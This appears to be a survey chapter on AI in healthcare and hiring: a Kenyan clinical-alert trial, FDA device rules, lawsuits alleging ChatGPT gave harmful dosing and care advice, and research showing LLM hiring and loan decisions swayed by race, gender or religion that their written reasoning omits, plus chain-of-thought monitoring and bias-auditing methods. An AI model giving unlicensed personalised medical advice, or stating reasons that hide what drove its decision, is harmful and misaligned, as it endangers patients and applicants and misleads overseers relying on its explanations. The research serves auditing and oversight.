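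Clinicians' decisions seemed to improve. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases, probably because many clinicians followed only part of the sound advice they received. Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial offered no incentives to follow the alerts.

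Participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues made the opposite mistake by following biased recommendations. A person who makes the final decision may therefore defer to the AI too much or too little, depending on the setting.

### Interrupting a clinician and answering a patient

The two sets of results are hard to compare directly because one trial used invented scenarios and the others used real visits. But both included GPT-4o, so the difference in how people used it is useful to know.

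At Penda, the model receives notes from a clinician who has examined the patient and knows which facts matter. If vital signs are missing, a red alert prompts the clinician to measure them. In the Oxford trial, the model received only what a participant thought to mention.

AI Consult also works when the clinician doesn't suspect a problem. An earlier version worked only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound when she listened to an infant through a stethoscope. A parent without a stethoscope could not have told a chatbot about the sound. Njeri said she would normally have missed its significance and sent the child home, but she credits the tool with prompting her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

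Korom and colleagues warn that clinicians begin to ignore alerts if the threshold for issuing them is too low. When Penda first tested the tool, it issued too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history. Penda's managers could see which alerts clinicians ignored and adjust the instructions or retrain staff, but a company that runs a public chatbot usually can't see whether a user went to hospital.

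Finally, clinicians have the training to reject a bad alert, so they can protect patients from the 4% of alerts that the panel found unsafe or inappropriate, if they recognise them. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice because they can't afford a doctor has no clinician to check the answer.

### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which US law defines largely by intended use. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease can be a device even if it contains the same model as a general chatbot.

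In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives four criteria for the exemption, which excludes, for instance, software that analyses medical images. According to CITI Program, a training provider, the software must also support the clinician's decision rather than drive it, and let the clinician understand the reasons for its recommendations. AI Consult might qualify in the United States, since it gives reasons and leaves decisions to the clinician. Kenya's device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit.

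A chatbot that advises patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, because no clinician reviews its advice. CITI Program says decision support for patients and caregivers is generally "device territory".

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 to ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment for a clinician to review, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers, so the position of patient chatbots is much the same as before.

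That position is mostly outside device regulation. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. OpenAI's disclaimer for ChatGPT Health warns users and also serves a legal purpose, because it describes an intended use that would keep the product outside the device rules. The disclaimer may not be enough, since regulators can also consider how a company promotes a product, and OpenAI promotes the role of physicians in shaping this one.

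The FDA is still deciding how to regulate generative AI. In August it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper isn't even draft guidance. According to the law firm Katten, it suggests stricter expectations for products that work more independently or affect more serious decisions. It also proposes a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on a doctor's training, in which a product would have to pass benchmarks and then be shown to work in clinical use. The Oxford results support the second step, because benchmark scores were a poor guide to how people would use the models. The paper also suggests monitoring the underlying model after a product goes on sale, which would help with unannounced changes like those Facchini found.

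Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. A clinic can't inspect GPT-4o's training, but Penda chose the instructions and alert thresholds, and its clinicians decided what to do about each alert. Making the developer responsible for everything would ignore those choices. Without clearer rules, though, a clinician could be blamed for following a bad alert or for overriding a good one.

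### Lawsuits over medical advice

Several users and bereaved families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's medical advice. The accounts below are allegations that no trial has yet tested.

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 after asking ChatGPT about dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o suggested he stay at home, "recliner-bound", until he had been through at least eight to ten more episodes. A couple of weeks later he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the lungs' arteries. Doctors told him that his immobility had probably made it worse, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. He is seeking damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health, although OpenAI launched that product six months after his illness.

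This lawsuit came after the family of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose, made a similar argument in May. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by giving him personalised advice on drug doses, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. The Next Web, citing Futurism, nevertheless calls the later lawsuit the first known to argue that a general chatbot's maker should be liable for bad medical advice.

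Two more cases followed in October. David Rosenthal, from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses before he was admitted to hospital with mental health problems (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). She died in February (Hill, *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*, 2026).

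### How far disclaimers protect the company

OpenAI's main reply to Winters is that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. A spokesperson also compared using it to searching the internet, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026).

That disclaimer helps OpenAI more against some legal claims than others. The Nelson family relies partly on a California law that forbids AI from appearing to give medical advice from a licensed person. A clear statement that ChatGPT is not a doctor directly answers that claim. It is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI designed a defective product, because a product can be unreasonably dangerous even if the company warns people about it. A chatbot that writes a dosing schedule for one person has also gone beyond what the disclaimer describes.

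The comparison with internet search is also imperfect, because a search engine mainly points people to pages that others wrote for a general audience, whereas ChatGPT writes a reply about the user's own symptoms. Winters alleges that he received several hundred such messages.

OpenAI responded differently to the Nelson case. It called his situation "heartbreaking", said the version he used was no longer available and pointed out that ChatGPT had refused his first request about drugs, ABC15 reports. That refusal shows OpenAI had built in a safeguard, but a refusal doesn't protect a user if the model gives the advice later. Withdrawing the old version reduces the risk to future users and weakens the case for halting OpenAI's current health products. It doesn't settle whether the old version was safe enough to release.

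People who sue over chatbot advice can often produce the whole conversation, an advantage over Derek Mobley, who can't see how Workday's software scored him. Proving that the advice caused the harm is harder. OpenAI could argue that Winters would have stayed at home anyway. The Oxford trial somewhat supports this, since people without a chatbot also underestimated how urgently they needed care. Winters can answer that he followed specific instructions to limit his movement, rather than simply misjudging his symptoms.

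## A hiring bias that the model's written reasons leave out

A saved conversation shows what a model wrote, but it may not show why. This matters in hiring because some tools, such as Workday's Spotlight, now give recruiters a written explanation for each score. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a bias that models' explanations left out completely. Where they had access to a model's internals, they removed most of the bias by editing its activations.

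### How a realistic prompt brought the bias back

In paired tests from earlier studies, instructing the model not to discriminate had brought the gap between groups close to zero, so this kind of bias looked easy to prevent.

Karvonen and Marks adapted these tests, using 111 résumés of IT workers. They changed only the name and pronouns, to signal race (Black or White) and gender, and the model decided whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was several paragraphs on fair hiring. With an otherwise bare prompt, the gaps between groups were again about two percentage points or less.

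They then made the prompt more like one an employer might write by naming a real company, such as Meta, and adding a description of its culture from its careers page. They kept the anti-bias instructions. Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

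Asking the model for a short explanation before its decision made those gaps disappear, but they came back when the prompt also limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps reached 12 points, and any bias that appeared favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

The bias stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from the text of Meta's careers page. Those passages therefore don't seem to explain the bias's direction, and its cause remains unclear. The direction is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results from newer models. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports the same preference for women with Japanese prompts and résumés, and finds fairness instructions similarly weak.

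The prompts still contained no detailed job description, which made them unrealistic in an important way. A vendor's real prompt might produce a larger gap, a smaller one or none.

### Sixty-three changed decisions

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' stated reasoning for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o read it. In the settings where the decisions were biased, neither method found any explanation that mentioned race or gender.

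The researchers looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason at length before answering. In one setting, it offered interviews to Black and female candidates at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but none of its reasoning about those résumés acknowledged race or gender.

One résumé described a military IT specialist with about 20 years' experience and a degree in electrical engineering. Claude accepted the candidate when the name was Tamika Williams and rejected the same candidate when the name was Todd Baker. Both times, it listed much the same strengths and the same doubts about the government background and the résumé's format. But it concluded that Williams's core skills were transferable, while Baker's lack of experience at a modern technology company might keep him out of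 the top tier.

Each explanation looks sensible on its own. A recruiter who read only the one about Baker would find a real weakness in his résumé and have no reason to suspect that his name mattered.

Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In those cases race and gender played no part, so the written reasons were right not to mention them. But chance would push decisions both ways about equally, so it can't explain a consistent gap of 10 points. The failure to mention race or gender also doesn't show that the model was hiding something on purpose.

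### A college in place of a name

An employer might try to solve the problem by deleting names. Karvonen and Marks tested this by adding one line to anonymous résumés, which said that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or had mostly White students (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar academic standing in the same two areas, Washington and Atlanta.

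The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. This result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race, because a college can signal other things, such as prestige. The repair is better evidence, because Karvonen and Marks built it from texts that had nothing to do with these colleges, and it also reduced this gap.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

The repair relies on the common finding that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in a language model's activations. Researchers can treat the activations at one point in the model as a position in space. If texts about women tend to lie on one side and otherwise similar texts about men on the other, the line from one group's average position to the other's gives the direction.

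For race, the method has four steps, which Karvonen and Marks carried out separately in each layer of the model:

1. Run two sets of texts through the model, one with signals that a person is Black and one with signals that a person is White. Average the activations for each set, to get **r₁** and **r₂**.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its usual spread, so that a few very variable numbers don't dominate, and rescale the list to length 1. This is the direction, **u**.
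3. Measure how far along **u** each average lies, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. Whenever the model reads a new text, move each activation **v** along **u** until it reaches the midpoint.

In symbols, where a dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

*b* = ½ (**r₁** · **u** + **r₂** · **u**)

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

In this invented example, activations have two numbers, while real ones have thousands. Suppose the average is (7, 10) for Black names and (1, 2) for White names, and both numbers have the same spread. The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so **u** is (0.6, 0.8). The first average lies at 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 10 = 12.2 along this direction and the second at 2.2, so the midpoint is 7.2.

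Now the model reads one résumé under two names, and the activations are (6, 7) and (3.6, 3.8).

| | Black name | White name |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before the edit | (6, 7) | (3.6, 3.8) |
| Position along **u** | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Distance from the midpoint | +2 | −2 |
| Amount subtracted | (1.2, 1.6) | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| Activation after the edit | (4.8, 5.4) | (4.8, 5.4) |

After the edit the two activations are identical, so later layers cannot use them to tell the names apart. Real activations would not match exactly, because they would also differ in other ways. The edit leaves anything at right angles to **u** unchanged, so information about skills and experience can survive it.

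Karvonen and Marks first tried moving activations to zero along the direction. This worked for two models, but Gemma 3 could no longer give valid answers, perhaps because zero was outside the normal range of its activations. In the example, that range is about 2 to 12 along **u**, which excludes zero but has 7.2 in the middle.

They made the edit for race and gender together, at every layer and every piece of text. The texts in step 1 were short invented scenarios from an earlier study, in which anti-bias instructions had worked well. The models must therefore have represented race and gender even when these had little effect on their decisions, and the same directions also worked on real résumés.

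### What the repair achieved and what it cost

The edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5 points. It worked with different companies, the top-10% rule and the college test. The effect of the written instructions, by contrast, had varied between prompts.

To check whether editing had damaged the models, Karvonen and Marks tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They also compared how often the models offered an interview.

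| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before* | Interview rate after* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

*With the realistic prompts.

The loss of general ability was negligible for two models and noticeable for Gemma 3 12B. The changes in interview rates are more concerning. They were at most 1.8 points with simple prompts, but Gemma 3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points with realistic ones.

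Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes with realistic prompts mainly to correcting bias. That can't fully explain the change in Gemma 3 12B. If the rates for two groups of equal size are 12 points apart and the edit brings both to some level in between, the overall rate can move by at most 6 points. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general. An employer would have to set a new cut-off and check that the model still picked the better candidates, which MMLU doesn't test.

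The study also didn't compare the edit with further training, which might remove the bias as well.

The largest limit of the edit is that it requires access to the model's weights, so vendors that rent a model can't make it. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini showed the same bias, but Karvonen and Marks edited only the four models in the table, all of which have published weights.

The edit also covers only the attributes that someone has chosen, here two racial groups and two genders. Age and disability would each need a separate direction, and the edit can't cover a factor that nobody has thought of.

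### A search for factors that nobody listed

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used a black-box method to automate the search for such factors. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if it shifts a model's decisions but the model seldom or never cites it as a reason. They tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, on decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions.

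**Proposing factors.** Software sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 and lists factors that might sway a decision. It works from the applications alone, without seeing the answers of the model under test. For the hiring task, this produced 257 distinct factors.

**Making pairs.** A second model rewrites each application in two versions, one with more of the feature and one with less or none. A third model checks each pair for other differences that could affect the decision, and the researchers discard a feature if too many of its pairs have them. They discarded 167 of the 257 hiring features. They dropped résumé length because the shorter versions also lost achievements, and age because adding jobs from 20 years ago makes an applicant look more experienced as well as older. The study therefore has no hiring results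 on age, the subject of the collective action against Workday.

**Testing.** The model under test judges both versions of each application, and only pairs with different decisions count as evidence. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, 70 applicants succeed only with the feature and 30 only without it. The feature then raises the success rate by 4 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 tests.

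When researchers test many features, some will pass by chance, so they require stronger evidence for each. With 80 features, the usual 5% threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 80, or about 0.06%. The test starts with about 200 applications, then doubles the number at each stage and drops features that are very unlikely to reach the threshold.

**Checking the reasons.** Another model checks whether the stated reasoning cites the feature as a reason. Repeating that an applicant is Hindu doesn't count, but calling religion irrelevant does. A feature is excluded if the model cites it in more than 30% of either its ordinary answers or the cases where the decision changed.

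The chosen cutoff of 30% means a factor can count as unverbalized even if the model cites it in a quarter of the relevant cases. The exact cutoff has limited effect, because models tended to cite a feature either often or hardly ever. Only 8% of the features had citation rates between 20% and 40% in the changed cases.

### Religion, race and a well-paid janitor

Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions than for otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion, or about 93 extra approvals over the 2,500 applications in the test. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed, well below the threshold. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude's reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed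 by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

Another pair of loan applications described a janitor in Ohio with a stated income of $156,564. Claude rejected the application that called him Caucasian, finding the income implausible for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. It approved the one that called him African American and described the income as strong. This preference for minority applicants was larger, at 6.0 points, and Claude almost never cited ethnicity.

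The suspicion about the janitor's income was reasonable, but the model was wrong to apply it to only one version. A reader can see this error only by comparing the two.

Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 unverbalized biases of 1.5 to 6.0 points. Grok accounted for three. Of the other 49, 43 concerned gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and all 43 favoured women or minorities. The remaining six concerned features that an auditor might not have thought to test. In loan decisions, some models favoured applications in fluent or formal English, and one preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish although the job didn't require it.

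Not every such factor is unfair. Good English, for example, may be relevant to some jobs. Whoever runs the method has to judge which factors are unfair.

The models' written reasons did mention many other factors. When the researchers later tested English proficiency in hiring, it raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, far more than any hidden bias, and was cited in the reasoning in 79% of responses. Stated reasoning can therefore be informative about the main grounds for a decision while leaving out a smaller effect of race or gender.

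An audit that looks only for hidden factors could give a good result to a model that discriminates openly. In admissions, Grok discussed applicants' minority status in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok had no unverbalized biases in that task, largely because the filter had removed the factors it discussed. In loan decisions, it sometimes mentioned such traits only to dismiss them as irrelevant. The same audit could also give a good result to a model that calls race irrelevant but is influenced by it anyway.

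### How dependable the search is

Arcuschin and colleagues tested what their method would miss by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and either hide or state that bias. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, identified the direction of each correctly, and correctly set aside all 40 stated ones. It missed the other six because the model that checks the reasoning wrongly judged that the bias was mentioned there.

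Five runs of the loan test on one model all found a gender bias, but only two found a preference for minority ethnicities. A single run that finds no bias is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased. No two runs found biases in opposite directions.

The published 95% confidence interval includes zero for a third of the 52 biases. These intervals appear to treat the two versions of an application as unrelated samples, which would overstate the uncertainty, because the test is paired and therefore more precise.

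The study cost about $5,000 in fees to AI companies. The researchers estimate that a new test of one model, with 1,000 applications and 100 features, would cost $80 to $200 to prepare and $10 to $350 to run. An employer could afford that, but it would need to be able to send altered applications through the tool it uses.

### What access to the model added

Arcuschin and colleagues used the résumé collection from Karvonen and Marks for their hiring task and found the same preferences for women and for Black candidates. The effects they found were smaller, mostly 3 to 5 points. They attribute this to their models always reasoning before deciding, and to strict statistical rules that exclude borderline results.

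Karvonen and Marks had also discovered the bias by changing names and counting interviews. Neither team needed a model's activations to find a factor that the reasoning left out, but a person or program had to propose the factor first.

Access to the activations also gave evidence about the cause, since an edit aimed at race shrank the gap between colleges too. It also provided a remedy when instructions had failed. Without that access, someone who finds a bias can change the prompt and test again, switch models or stop using the tool, but can't edit the part of the computation that produces the bias.

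Karvonen and Marks also looked for signs inside the models that would predict a bias before it showed up in decisions. Models with more race- and gender-related features in their activations seemed to become more biased with realistic prompts. They drew no firm conclusion because they had few models, could run the analysis in many ways, and got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

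### When stated reasoning is a better guide

Much of the research on this question uses hints. A researcher adds a hint to a prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and checks whether a model that changes its answer to B mentions the hint. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

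To use a hint of this kind, the model only has to copy the answer. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that stated reasoning becomes much more reliable when a model can't reach its answer without writing out the steps. Dhoot repeated their experiment with 11 models from six families and got a similar result. The models' written reasoning often left out simple hints they had followed, but seldom left out hints that required calculation.

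METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the chain of thought (CoT) to a scratchpad in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model uses the scratchpad for work it can't do without writing out the steps. The scratchpad can be useful to a monitor even if it doesn't record every influence on the answer.

Two studies from 2026 support the idea that a model's written reasoning matters more on harder tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) took correct chains of reasoning, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On school mathematics, Google's Gemma 2 9B ended up with a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, so its answers mostly didn't depend on the written steps. On hard reasoning problems, the rate was 40.9%.

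*Reasoning Theater* (2026) studied two models using probes, which are simple programs trained to predict a model's likely answer from its activations. On easier questions that mainly required recall, the probes could often identify the answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged in the probes and the text at about the same pace.

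But a model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when the model needs it to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues showed this with a difficult medical diagnosis task in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). They selected cases in which a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without writing out its reasoning, so the text couldn't merely justify an answer it already had. They then compared the results with and without a detail such as the patient's sex.

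Their measure is a minimum share of the correct answers that must have depended on the detail:

Minimum share = (success rate with the detail − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the detail

If a model is right 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% when it isn't, sex must have influenced at least 20% of its correct answers. In the experiment, this minimum was 19% for sex and 24% for another clinical detail. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Sex can be a legitimate clue to a diagnosis, so this isn't necessarily a bias, but a doctor who read the reasoning would get an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer.

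Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need written steps for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, but still take account of age or sex in a single internal step that doesn't appear in the text. They expect, but have not yet tested, that stated reasoning becomes reliable only when the model has to devote many consecutive steps to the factor.

This distinction may also explain an awkward result from Anthropic, whose models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. A hint gives away the answer to a hard question as easily as to an easy one. Whether a model mentions a factor probably depends on how much work it takes to use that factor, not on how hard the question is. Using a name on a résumé takes almost no work, so hiring is a poor setting for relying on stated reasoning, even if the rest of the application is difficult to weigh.

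Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to solve this. Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models built on the same base, only one of which had this training. On loan applications, each model had three biases that it didn't mention in its written reasons, and the two models cited almost the same share of the factors that influenced them.

Instructions can also make a model's reasoning leave out what influenced its answer. In another of their experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with political statements 32 points more often when told to answer as a radical Republican, and its reasoning mentioned that identity 48% of the time. When the researchers also told it to conceal the identity, the increase was 39 points and the reasoning never mentioned it. Job applicants normally can't see whether a vendor's instructions tell the model to conceal an influence.

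Researchers often trust a model's stated reasoning too much. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers on the subject and found that about 22% treated stated reasoning as an explanation of how a model reached its answer. The paper recommends continuing to use stated reasoning for communication and monitoring, but verifying it before using it as an explanation.

A recruiter can partly follow that advice. If a tool lists a lack of cloud software experience as a reason against an applicant, the recruiter can check the résumé and correct any mistake. Finding out whether the applicant's name also affected the result requires a paired test on many applications.

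## Auditing a model from outside and from inside

An auditor who varies many features at random, rather than just one as in a paired test, can measure how much each one affects the model's output. In August, Gillani and Baig (2026) used this approach in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* to find out what leads a model to recommend one doctor over another.

### What makes a model recommend a doctor

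Gillani and Baig invented profiles of family doctors. Each profile gave a patient rating, the number of reviews, a fee, years in practice and other details, and a name that suggested a gender and one of five ethnic groups. A program set each feature independently at random. The models received five profiles at a time, recommended one doctor to a patient and gave a reason in one or two sentences. The patient was new in town, had a chronic condition or had no insurance.

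Randomising the profiles separates features that go together in real doctors. If highly rated doctors also charge more, it is hard to tell from real recommendations whether the rating or the fee made the difference. In the random profiles, doctors rated 4.7 had, on average, the same fees, names and list positions as doctors rated 3.9, so if models choose the higher-rated doctors more often, the rating must be the reason.

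Six of the seven models were small and had published weights, and the seventh was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Together they gave 40,068 usable answers. A random choice would pick each doctor 20% of the time, and the table shows how much each feature changed that rate. Gillani and Baig also converted the effects into money. Raising the fee from $90 to $190 lowered a doctor's chance of being picked by 20 percentage points, or 0.2 points per dollar, so a feature that adds 2.5 points has the same effect as a $12.50 discount.

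| Feature | Change in the chance of a recommendation | Equivalent discount |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 points | $157 |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 | $42 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +3.8 | $19 |
| South Asian name instead of White | +2.9 | $14 |
| Hispanic name instead of White | +2.8 | $14 |
| Video or phone appointments | +2.8 | $14 |
| Female name instead of male | +2.5 | $12.50 |
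| First in the list instead of lower down (average) | +2.3 | $11 |
| Black name instead of White | +1.3 | $7 |

Doctors with East Asian names did no better or worse than those with White names, and a link to a university hospital made no clear difference. The penalty for list position fell on doctors near the bottom. Compared with first place, fourth place lost 3.3 points and fifth place lost 6.2. If a chatbot receives doctors in alphabetical order, those with names late in the alphabet could lose patients for no medical reason.

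The dollar values are averages over very different patients. A female name was worth $31 when the patient was new in town but only about $2 when the patient had no insurance, because the choice then depended mostly on the fee.

The tilts towards women and minorities resemble those in many newer hiring tests, but the estimates for each group are rough. Gillani and Baig found that different names from the same group did not do equally well. Each group had only four first names and four surnames, so a few names that did especially well could account for part of a group's advantage.

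The rating appeared in the models' stated reasons 57% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, and the fee 42% to 56%. Gender or ethnicity appeared in at most 0.03% of cases and list position in at most 4%. Gillani and Baig conclude that a rule requiring models to explain themselves would have revealed none of these tilts, and that regulators should rely on repeated behavioural audits instead.

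The evidence for the first part of that conclusion is strong, although a reason of one or two sentences has little room for a factor that carries about 3% of the total weight. Even a perfectly honest model would probably mention only the rating. The second part goes further than the experiment, which did not try an audit from inside. The test does have the advantage of being easy to repeat, because the profiles are fixed and anyone can run it on a new model with one command. This helps when models change too often for yearly audits to keep up.

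The results may not apply to the larger models that most patients use. In a small pilot, Gillani and Baig gave the same 50 sets of profiles to four Claude models. These models also chose women somewhat more often, and they chose East Asian names 31% to 36% of the time and White names 12% to 19%. But if East Asian names happened to be assigned to better-rated doctors in those sets, every model would show the same pattern.

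### A language model as the auditor

Gillani and Baig had to decide which features to vary. Two studies from November 2026 left that decision to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models it audited were clinical prediction models, not language models. They take a list of facts about a patient and return a risk.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight clinical prediction models on records from a large stroke trial. They made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, for example by reporting a 50% risk as 27%. In others, the effect of a risk factor such as age was reversed, or the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary cut-off. Astra, the language model auditing them, could only submit invented patients and read the predictions.

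Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors. But Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but small, while 15% of all checked reports described a problem the researchers could not find in the model. Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, so somebody would have to sort its reports before acting on them.

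Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws. They knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, but Astra's instructions named the same three. The study therefore doesn't show how well a script or Astra would do if nobody knew what might be wrong.

Liu and Yang's *Computation, not weight access* (2026) tested whether seeing a model's weights helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. One network learned from records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. The auditor, Astra, had a tool for running calculations and found the affected group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. It also recovered other planted relationships equally well with or without the weights, in networks with up to 38,401 weights.

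Astra needed the weights only to repair the network, and repair was the task it did worst. Its better repairs removed most of the bias but also changed the predictions for other patients.

These results are encouraging for auditors without inside access, but they may not apply to language models. The stroke models take 25 inputs, most of them yes-or-no facts, so an auditor can vary each one methodically. A language model that screens CVs takes free text, where an applicant's gender can show in a name, a sports club or a choice of adjectives, and an auditor can't test every phrase that might suggest it.

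### Turning a concept up and down

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, try to avoid this problem by changing the concept inside the model. They measure a bias by moving the model's activations back and forth along a steering vector, which is a direction in the activations. Karvonen and Marks used a similar direction to remove a bias.

For gender, the audit has five steps:

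1. Run texts full of gender stereotypes through the model and calculate the direction, **v**. Texts that the model itself associates strongly with one gender count for more.
2. Remove any explicit mention of gender from the application, or replace it with a neutral word.
3. Move the application's activation to a neutral point along the direction, which removes whatever gender signal remains.
4. Add the vector back in 11 different amounts, from −1 (masculine) through 0 to 1 (feminine), and record the model's output each time.
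5. Fit a straight line to the outputs. Its slope is the bias score.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are:

**h**′ = **h** − *ρ* **û** + *λ* **v**, where *ρ* = (**h** − **h₀**) · **û**

Here **h** is the application's activation, **h₀** is the average activation for neutral texts, and **û** is **v** rescaled to length 1. The number *ρ* measures how far the application lies from neutral along the direction, and *λ* is the amount of the concept that the auditor adds back. The score is then:

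Bias score = change in output ÷ change in *λ*

Suppose a model gives an applicant a 35% chance of being a bad credit risk when *λ* is −1, 30% when it is 0 and 25% when it is 1. The slope is −5 percentage points per unit of *λ*, so the model rates masculine applicants as riskier. The auditor sets a limit in advance, and the model passes if its average slope across applications is closer to zero than the limit.

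Cyberey and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion weights, including some specialised in law, finance or medicine. The models made simulated decisions about criminal trials, loans, university admissions and medical exam questions. For comparison, the researchers also ran ordinary black-box tests that changed the stated gender or race, or a cue to it such as a first name or dialect.

Both methods mostly found little bias on admissions and medical questions, with gaps usually below one percentage point. This counts in their favour, because an audit that found bias everywhere would be useless.

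The loan task used 1,000 real profiles from a German dataset. When the researchers changed the stated gender, Llama 3.1 was only 0.69 points more likely to call men a bad credit risk. The steering audit gave a score of 5.11 in the same direction. An auditor who relied only on the outside test would probably have passed the model.

The two scores measure different changes, so the gap between them doesn't mean that the real bias was seven times larger than it looked. The outside score compares "male" with "female", while the inside score is the change for one unit of *λ*, which is half the distance between the two ends. The size of that unit also depends on how the researchers scale the vector.

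### How far to trust the slope

In the trial task, the model read a few words spoken by a defendant and decided whether to convict, with no other evidence. The researchers measured racial bias in four ways. From outside, they compared verdicts for African American dialect and mainstream English, then repeated the test with the defendant's race stated. From inside, they used one vector built from dialect texts and another from texts about racial identity. In the table, a positive score means more convictions for Black defendants.

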